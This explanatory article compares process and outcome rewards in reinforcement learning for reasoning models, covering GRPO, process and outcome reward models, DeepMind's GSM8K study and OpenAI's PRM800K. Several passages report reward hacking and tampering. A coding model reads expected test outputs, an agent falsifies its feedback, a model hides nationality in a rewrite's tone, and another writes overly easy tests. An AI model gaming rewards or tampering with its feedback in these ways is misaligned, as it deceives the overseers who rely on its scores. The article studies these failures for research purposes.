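# Expert Ratings of Reasoning Steps versus Outcome Rewards in Training Reasoning Models

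## Process rewards, outcome rewards and where each comes from

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate work before giving an answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the end result, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. A process reward depends on the individual steps of the work. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which of the two trains better models, mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can obtain both. The question also matters for training models to do research, because an expert can assess a research plan in an afternoon, while the results may take years.

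A reward can come from someone's judgment of the work or from a procedure that measures something about it. This source is separate from how finely the reward divides the work, since a person can grade a whole solution and a program can score a single step. The literature often does not distinguish between the two.

### How the training works

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model is therefore a policy, a rule for choosing what to write next given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy.

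The aim is to raise the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce. Nobody can add up that average over every possible text, but a sample is enough to find out which way to adjust the model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the rule that most methods start from:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

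Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, J for the average reward, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its reward. The last term is the probability that the policy gave to token a at position t, given the preceding text s. For every token in a sampled rollout, training shifts the weights in the direction that would make that token more likely, in proportion to the rollout's reward.

Training on raw rewards is noisy. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, a failed attempt doesn't change the model, and a success on a trivial question counts as much as one on a hard question. So the usual methods train on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a half-finished text. The critic has to be about as large as the policy, which, according to Shen and colleagues, roughly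 doubles the memory and computing needed.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and compares each with the rest:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the method, sampled 64 rollouts per question in that first paper and 16 for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

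Four rollouts on an invented problem are enough to show how an outcome reward works. Pens cost £3 each, and Maya buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? The reward is 1 for the right answer, £8, and 0 for any other.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 9 | 0 | −1 |
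| C | 4 + 3 = 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 × 3 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 8 | 1 | +1 |

The mean of the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage is therefore (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for each success and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for each failure. If only one rollout had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which would have given the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A success therefore counts for more when it is rare. If all four rollouts had succeeded or all four failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

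### Which step earned the reward?

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In rollout B, the multiplication is correct and only the subtraction is wrong, but training makes both steps less likely. The problem is worse in rollout D, where two errors (4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8) cancel out. Because the final answer matches, training reinforces both mistakes as strongly as it reinforces the correct work in rollout A.

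Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called the credit-assignment problem. Outcome rewards can still separate good steps from bad over thousands of rollouts, though slowly and with a lot of noise. A model that writes 4 × 3 = 14 will usually reach the wrong answer, £6, and lose credit, while one that writes 4 × 3 = 12 will usually finish correctly. Averaging cannot fix a wrong step that reliably leads to a right answer, because the reward then favours the error every time.

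Longer attempts make the noise worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a solution to a grade-school word problem at about 500 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's average attempt at a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, at about 23,000. Attempts are even longer when models act as agents, calling tools and editing files over many turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts.

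Process rewards address the problem directly. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses them. It pools the step rewards of the whole group, then normalises each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each token gets the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose a perfect judge scores the pen problem, giving a step 1 if it and every earlier step are right, and 0 otherwise. Rollout A gets 1 and 1, rollout B gets 1 and 0, and the other two get 0 for both steps. These eight rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so a 1 becomes +1.29 and a 0 becomes −0.77.

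The correct multiplication in rollout B now gets +0.52, and the incorrect subtraction gets −0.77. Rollout D, which the answer check had rewarded in full, gets −1.55 on its first step and −0.77 on its second. The credit is more fine-grained than before but still inexact, because each sum includes later steps, so a good early step can get negative credit if a long run of bad steps follows it.

### Reward models and the two kinds of error

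No perfect judge exists, and people cannot read every rollout in a training run, so developers often train a second network to do the scoring. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from solutions with checked final answers. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels, marks of correct, incorrect or neutral on single steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two as

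$$p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

where q is the problem and x the solution. The ORM returns one probability, that the final answer is right. The PRM returns a probability for each step t, given the problem and the steps before it. Rollout D would enter an ORM's training data as a correct solution and a PRM's as two incorrect steps.

Reward models are also used outside training, in best-of-N selection, where the policy generates N solutions and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. For a PRM, the step scores must first be combined into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is right. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a solution a score of 0.41. The product shrinks as solutions grow (twenty steps at 0.95 each come to 0.36), so it favours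 short ones. Best-of-N does not change the policy, so a reward model that picks well from a fixed set of solutions may still fail once a policy trains against it and starts to produce solutions unlike any in the set.

Two error rates recur in the experiments, both from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Final-answer error is the share of problems that a model answers wrongly. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose reasoning contains a wrong step, according to human annotators. If the four pen solutions had been one model's answers to four different problems, its final-answer error would be 50 percent because two of the four answers are wrong. Its trace error would also be 50 percent because one of the two right answers rests on bad arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues exclude wrong answers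 from trace error because a simple check of the final answer already catches those, and they wanted to count the mistakes that this check misses.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define it as reaching a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Both judged and measured rewards can be hacked. Models trained on people's ratings learn to tell users what they want to hear, and a coding model can read the expected outputs in the test file and write a program that returns them one by one.

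### Source and grain

Crossing the source of a reward with its grain gives four combinations, and developers have used all of them.

| | Reward for each step | Reward for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| **From judgment** | Human labels on single steps | Expert grades for whole proofs |
| **From measurement** | Step scores computed from final answers | Answer checks and unit tests |

OpenAI collected PRM800K, the largest early set of human step labels, for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels. Expert grades suit proofs, which have no final answer to check, and were used to train the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Answer checks and unit tests are verifiable rewards, which are computed by a fixed rule or program.

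A reasoning step can be scored without anyone judging it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that stops a solution partway, has the model finish it many times, and checks the final answers. If seven of eight continuations from the step 4 × 3 = 12 reach the correct answer of £8, that step scores 0.875. The score estimates how often the step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true.

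Steps can also be measured without using final answers. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models build programs out of parts with declared input and output types, so software can check each step against those types without human labels or a model trained on them.

The table's categories overlap in places. People write answer keys and test suites, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, so human judgment enters a measured reward before training starts. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who rates a step may be rating the result they expect from it.

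A reward model stands between the source of the reward and the policy. An ORM trained on answer checks has a measured source, but its score is a prediction, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* did not use learned outcome or process reward models for its reasoning tasks. Objections to process rewards that say a policy can game a PRM, such as the one in *VeriGate* (2026), are therefore objections to learned scorers. They would apply equally to an ORM, but not to a program that checks steps.

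### How the two questions became one

The debate took its present form from "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", an April 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun for Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based, where people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly, to outcome-based, where developers optimise the whole system for its final results. They preferred process because it can work where outcome data hardly exist, as in long-range forecasting, policy and AI alignment research, and because it leaves no outcome measure for a powerful system to game. They conceded that the history of machine learning was a "bitter lesson of outcomes winning". They also claimed little originality, and Ought gave Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most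 of the credit for any new ideas.

In that essay, "process" means both small steps and human understanding of them. Many of the experiments that followed also combined the two. They compared a reward model trained on human step labels with one trained on answer checks, so both the granularity and the source of the feedback differed. If the model trained on step labels does better, the finer granularity may explain it, but so may the human graders, who would have marked rollout D as wrong even if they had graded whole solutions.

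Lightman and colleagues ran a side experiment to separate the effect of feedback's grain (steps or whole solutions) from the effect of its source. They used one large process reward model (PRM) in place of the human judge to supervise small reward models in two ways, by labelling steps and by grading whole solutions. A third series of small models learned from answer checks, and all three series used the same sets of solutions. Comparing the first two series isolates the effect of grain, while comparing the second and third isolates the effect of source.

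Farquhar and colleagues compared two versions of an experiment that differed only in the source of the reward for an intermediate step. Their model handled invented loan applications in two steps, first rewriting the application without the applicant's nationality and then deciding from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. Both versions rewarded the rewriting step separately, and training ignored anything that happened later. When another language model judged the rewrite, nationality had no effect on the decisions. When the reward came from letting a frozen copy of the model decide and then scoring its decision, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, and the frozen copy detected it.

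So rewarding each step was not enough to give protection. It also mattered whether the reward came from an opinion of the step or from its results. The measurement was biased by design, unlike an answer key for arithmetic. The experiment is evidence against step scores computed from outcomes only to the extent that the outcome measure rewards the wrong thing.

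## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school word problems

In November 2022, seven months after Ought's essay, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems much like the pen problem. Each problem comes with a final answer and a worked solution written by a person, so they could supervise the same model either way without collecting new solutions.

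The 2022 accuracy figures are now out of date. By early 2025, frontier models scored about 95 percent on GSM8K and some developers had stopped reporting it, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as no longer being able to distinguish the top models reliably. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues also found faults in about 5 percent of GSM8K's questions, including one that puts a herd of cows in ten stalls and then in twenty. The 2022 experiment still matters because it also measured trace error, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains a wrong step.

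### From answers alone to full solutions

The model had 70 billion parameters. With five worked examples in its prompt and no further training, it got 41.5 percent of the problems wrong, even when the researchers took the most common answer from 96 attempts at each one.

They then trained the model in several ways, which they placed on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. The most outcome-based method trained the model only on whether its final answers were right, which takes one to four tokens of human labelling per question. The most process-based method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the human solutions, and it takes hundreds of tokens per question. Training against an ORM or a PRM fell in between.

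The reinforcement learning method was expert iteration, a simple method in which the policy generates many attempts, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the model trains to imitate those. The cycle then repeats with the improved policy. Answer-only training kept solutions whose final answer matched the reference answer. The ORM version kept the solutions that the ORM scored highest, and the PRM version built each solution one step at a time, picking the candidate step that the PRM scored highest. On the pen problem, answer-only training would keep rollouts A and D and throw away B and C.

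DeepMind chose annotators for the PRM with a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed a fifth of the data. That left 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution.

Annotators saw the reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's attempt. A step counted as correct only if it came before that mistake. The SFT model's most common answer was wrong on every problem they annotated, and they agreed on the location of the first mistake 92 percent of the time.

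### Similar answers, different reasoning

The table gives the main results in percent. "Majority" means taking the most common of 96 answers. "ORM" and "PRM" mean weighting each answer by the scores the reward model gave to the solutions that reached it.

| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Majority | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation (SFT) | Majority | 22.3 | 11.4 |
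| Imitation, then answer-only | Majority | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Answer-only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation (SFT) | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation (SFT) | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Training on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Training on final answers alone came within 1.2 percentage points of imitation on final-answer accuracy, with a tiny fraction of the labelling. But about one in five of its correct answers had a wrong step in the reasoning, compared with about one in nine for imitation.

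The first two rows are not a clean test of process against outcome *rewards*, because imitation isn't a reward and a human solution shows the model how to solve the problem, which a grade does not. A closer comparison is between the two rows where an ORM or a PRM chooses among the same SFT model's answers. There, the human step labels reduced final-answer error by 0.7 points and trace error by 0.9 points, a small gain for nearly ten thousand labels.

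Imitation followed by reinforcement learning reduced final-answer error from the previous published best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent with the ORM and 12.9 percent with the PRM. The lowest trace error was 3.4 percent, compared with a previous best of 14.0 percent. Uesato and colleagues attribute the 3.4 percent figure to imitation with PRM selection in their conclusion, but they report 3.5 percent for that method in their results section.

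One example of these wrong steps comes from a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-only model correctly worked out 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right answer, 12. The arithmetic is correct but the sentences around it are nonsense, and checking only the final answer does not discourage them.

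Uesato and colleagues picked that example because it was bad, but they also printed five chosen at random. In one, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65, then subtracts 55 from 120 to get 65. It then mistakes that 65 for the number sold and subtracts again, which gives the correct shortfall of 55. This is a real example of two errors cancelling, as in rollout D.

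Other solutions were marked wrong for minor flaws. An annotator failed one for a blank line, though the researchers would have passed it. In another, the marked step multiplies 60 cookies by $0.10 and gets $6, but the price includes a calculator's rounding error. Some of the 19.8 percent therefore reflects untidiness, and a model that has imitated human solutions has probably learned to be tidier as well as more correct.

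The ratings were also unreliable. Two people judging whether all the reasoning in a solution was correct agreed 87 percent of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

If both raters objected equally often, these two figures imply that each objected to about 11 percent of solutions, with both objecting to about 5 percent and at least one to about 18 percent. The measured trace error could therefore more than triple depending on whether one objection is enough or both are required. This disagreement is probably too small to explain the advantage of imitation over answer-only training, which is about eight points both with and without the ORM, but it is large enough to explain the difference between 4.4 and 3.5 percent.

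### How an answer-trained scorer learned to check steps

The ORM's training labels marked every step in a solution only by whether the final answer was right. Surprisingly, across all steps in a validation set, its predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85 percent) than with labels based on the final answer (77 percent).

Rollout B partly explains this. Its multiplication is correct and the subtraction that follows is wrong, so the outcome label marks both steps as failures. But when an ORM scores the multiplication, its input doesn't yet include the mistake, so its best prediction is that the solution will succeed, which matches the step label.

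That can't be the full explanation, because Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on final steps alone and found nearly the same pattern. At the last step, the ORM no longer has to predict how the solution will continue. The two kinds of label then differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake, so the ORM must have tended to mark those solutions down, even though its training labels counted them as correct.

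Their explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing, so it learns to predict whether a solution succeeds by looking for bad steps. The table supports this, since choosing answers with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a scorer that checked only the answer should have left it unchanged.

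It also explains the last row of the table. Replacing the answer check with ORM scores during training lowered trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. That drop is 6.9 of the 8 points separating answer-only training from imitation under the same ORM selection. Both versions used the ORM to choose answers at the end, so the improvement came from training. The answer check would keep rollout D as a good example, while an ORM that has learned to give 4 × 3 = 14 a low score would probably reject it.

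No human judged individual steps in that pipeline. The reward came from measured outcomes and applied to whole solutions, yet the model trained on it produced much cleaner reasoning. This counts against treating "process" and "human-labelled" as the same thing.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write out a check of a solution, label each step, and then give a verdict on the outcome. They rewarded only the verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, the model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

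Outcome labels alone aren't enough to produce good step scores. Fan and colleagues reran two older methods for getting step scores from outcome labels, using the same 3,200 solutions and a related model. The older methods reached only 26.7 and 28.6, while the new method scored 77.7 with that model. The older methods read a score directly off the network, whereas the new one writes out its check, which seems to explain the difference.

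### When to use which

Uesato and colleagues concluded from their results that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. The answer alone is enough when someone can validate it quickly, but the steps also matter when a student needs to learn from the explanation or a reader cannot trust a claim without its sources.

The data support the first half of the rule well, at least where only the answer counts. They also show a practical use for sound reasoning steps. When the researchers let the imitation model decline the 30 percent of questions on which the PRM had least confidence, its final-answer error fell fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 percent. The same procedure cut the answer-only model's error about threefold. Step-level scores are presumably a better guide to confidence when sound steps and right answers go together.

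Clean reasoning did not help on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder dataset, every version DeepMind tested got between 63 and 68 percent wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision.

The second half of the rule is a conjecture. Every GSM8K problem has an answer key, and the annotators worked with a reference solution beside them. The experiment did not test how well judges rate steps when they don't know the correct answer, which is when the rule recommends relying on them. Uesato and colleagues do concede that process feedback needs more human understanding. For example, a developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring power use and area, but rating each design decision would take an expert in chip layout.

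### Does judging single actions prevent tampering?

The DeepMind researchers also argue that process feedback can discourage an AI system from raising its reward by tampering with whatever produces the reward. For example, an assistant trained to maximise total user satisfaction might gradually nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to nudge them.

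GSM8K could not test this because a model solving a word problem cannot access the answer key. The evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). An agent collected apples in a simulated 3D room where the positions of blocks encoded its feedback, so it could falsify the feedback by pushing a block.

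With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost nothing. When training used approval of single actions as feedback and ignored later rewards, tampering fell to between 18 and 26 percent, depending on the learning algorithm. The agent stopped seeking out blocks but still grabbed one if it passed by.

A further change, decoupled approval, lowered the rate to between 6 and 12 percent. The agent samples two actions independently, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, so an action that corrupts the feedback can't inflate its own rating. For comparison, an agent whose real reward was out of reach disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by accident.

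So judging single actions helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. The judge was also unrealistically good, because it was a network trained beforehand on the true rewards. The theory assumes a supervisor who can foresee an action's long-term consequences. Penalising tampering directly did worse. The agent learned to move the blocks in ways that a trained detector missed, and tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

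The 2022 version of the argument also omits an important condition. Rating every step is not enough if training adds up the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a model that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, collected a high reward for the code, and did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. When the researchers kept the same two rewards but trained each step only on its own, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

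The tampering argument does not cover the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which credits each token with the rewards of all later steps. An early step can still earn more reward there by making later steps easier to score. But a model trained on each step's own reward alone cannot learn a good long-term plan unless the judge can recognize in advance that the plan is good.

### Does mathematics flatter outcome rewards?

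Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from their results. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages right steps. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. The researchers had data only from mathematics, so they could not test whether outcome rewards work better there than elsewhere. Even in mathematics, answer-only training left a trace error of 19.8 percent.

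Fan and colleagues make the same warning precise, for judges that learn from outcomes:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information the judge's written check, Z, adds about the true step labels, Y, beyond what the model got from its first reading, R. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome, D, after that first reading. The second depends on the judge's error rate, P_e, and shrinks as its verdicts become reliable. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the correct steps were known.

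The third term is close to zero in mathematics, so a judge that predicts outcomes well must also distinguish good steps from bad ones to some extent. The term is large where sound work often fails or sloppy work often succeeds, and the inequality then guarantees little. Consistent with this, the gains were much smaller when the judge assessed AI agents using tools, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent.

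Later work on mathematics offers mixed evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding correct answers encourages sound reasoning. It counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and another language model approves the reasoning. But its theoretical guarantee covers only the training problems.

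*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which a baseline model had only ever reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers had faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the questions were chosen to elicit this failure, but they show that it persisted in models released after the 2022 GSM8K comparison.

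The best test of the warning goes beyond mathematics. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. They measured whether the written reasoning influenced the answer by cutting it off at each point and making the model answer early. They also checked whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and became harder to follow in 17.

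Neither measure is the same as trace error, because reasoning can influence an answer and still be wrong. But the pattern is what Uesato and colleagues would have predicted. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero on both measures, all outside mathematics, including rotating a grid of numbers and solving small sudokus. When the model first learned to imitate just 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, before the answer-only training, its influence score on those tasks rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 and its accuracy improved.

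## OpenAI's 800,000 human step labels

DeepMind's human step labels had lowered final-answer error by less than a percentage point. Six months later, in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar comparison with a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4), about eighty times as many step labels, and harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a competition-level dataset on which DeepMind's models had failed about two-thirds of even the pre-algebra questions. This time the PRM clearly beat the ORM, even though the researchers scored only final answers.

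OpenAI used one fixed model, called the generator, to write all the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct solutions, but only so that it would put each step on a new line. The experiment therefore tested how well each reward model could choose among solutions the generator had already written.

### How people labelled the steps

The labels in PRM800K cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions but left out quality-control questions and solutions that a labeller could not finish. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 problems from its test set into training and kept the other 500 for testing.

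Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct, reasonable and moved the solution forward. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, was subtly misleading, or was technically valid but a poor idea. Any other step was negative. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong.

In one *PRM800K* entry, the problem was to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The generator's solution had 16 steps. The first two only set out a plan, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third gave the prime factorisation of 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked that step negative, rated four alternative versions of it, and left the remaining 13 steps unlabelled. The labeller spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on the entry.

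Before the main phase, each labeller had to rate 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75 percent of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test questions into each round and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far.

In an earlier phase, which supplied about 5 percent of the labels, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. In the main phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance and the labeller stopped at the first negative step.

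The researchers also became more selective about which solutions they showed labellers, because a reward model learns little from an obvious mistake. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem and the current best PRM ranked them. Labellers then received the highest-ranked solutions with a wrong final answer, which Lightman and colleagues called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each, so a label was likely to correct a real error. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

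As a result, only 13 percent of the solutions in the main phase ended in a correct answer, compared with 85 percent in the earlier phase. Still, 74 percent of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution often begins with correct steps.

These labels reflect known answers as well as human judgment. An answer check helped decide which solutions people saw, and labellers also saw the correct final answer. A labeller who knows that the answer is 40,000 can tell that a solution ending in 320,000 contains a mistake, and only has to find it. Lightman and colleagues withheld the reference solutions that DeepMind's annotators had used, to avoid biasing labellers towards one method, but provided the answers because these sometimes helped labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. The dataset therefore provides little evidence of how well people would rate steps in a problem that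 nobody has solved.

### From step probabilities to one score

Because a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, one doubtful step lowers the score sharply. Suppose one solution has five steps that each score 0.98, and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30. The first gets 0.98⁵ = 0.90 and the second gets 0.99⁴ × 0.30 = 0.29. Averaging would give much closer scores, 0.98 and 0.85, although the second solution probably contains an error. The PRM's score for the greatest-common-factor solution was 0.011.

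Stopping at the first error fits this way of scoring. Labelers rated a step only if the steps before it had been accepted, so the PRM learned the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are right. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is right.

It is also hard to define "correct" for steps that come after a mistake. After its error in the greatest-common-factor solution, the generator correctly counted the factors of 2 in 20!, and its last step followed logically from the wrong factorisation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, stop at the first error for this reason.

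Lightman and colleagues had two further reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. First, it kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the mistake's location. Second, marking the first mistake takes little extra work where no answer key exists, because a person already has to look for a mistake to grade the solution.

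### Results on MATH and on new exams

The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2 percent of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4 percent, a difference of 29 problems. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, was right on 69.6 percent. The PRM was the most accurate however many solutions it chose from, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

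The 500 problems have since become a benchmark called MATH-500, and newer models score well above the 2023 results. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* is 99.4 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *MATH 500* page, updated in January 2026.

MATH problems circulate online, so GPT-4 might have seen some of them in training. To check, the researchers also tested the methods on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. All came out after OpenAI had compiled the model's pretraining data. Each method used 100 solutions per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

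| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects, so what it had learned from MATH answers seems to have transferred badly. The samples are small, though, and the PRM beat majority voting by only two to five questions per AP subject.

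These results don't fairly compare step labels with outcome labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and was roughly ten times as large as the PRM's. The researchers had picked the PRM's solutions to be informative. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have worked poorly, since so few of those solutions end in a right answer. The researchers tried adding the PRM800K solutions to the ORM's random samples, but this didn't help.

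### A large reward model in place of people

A side experiment gives the fairer comparison. The large PRM labeled the training data in place of human judges, because hiring people to label every version of the data would have cost too much. The small models used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining than GPT-4, and the researchers varied the number of training solutions per problem from 1 to 200.

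At every amount of data, models trained on the large PRM's step labels outperformed those trained on its whole-solution verdicts or on answer checks. Labeling each step therefore helped even when the same judge supplied the labels. The source of the labels also mattered, since the judge's whole-solution verdicts worked noticeably better than answer checks. "Let's Verify Step by Step" explains this second gap by noting that an answer check approves solutions like rollout D, where two errors cancel, while the large PRM can catch the errors.

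"Let's Verify Step by Step" treats the judge's verdicts as the more relevant baseline for outcome supervision, on the grounds that MATH probably exaggerates the problem of right answers from wrong reasoning, but it leaves readers free to disagree. The answer-check series, where step labels have a larger advantage, is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for step labels or use a free answer key.

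The weak point of this experiment is that a network stands in for human judges. The network applies the same standard every time, but DeepMind's human raters had often disagreed about whether a solution's reasoning was sound. Human labels would be noisier, so the advantage of step labels might be smaller.

### How much the choice of solutions helped

The researchers could not afford to label a second large dataset of randomly chosen solutions, so they also used the small models to test whether choosing convincing wrong answers had been worthwhile. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they then selected for training, 80 percent were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20 percent were the highest-scoring of the rest.

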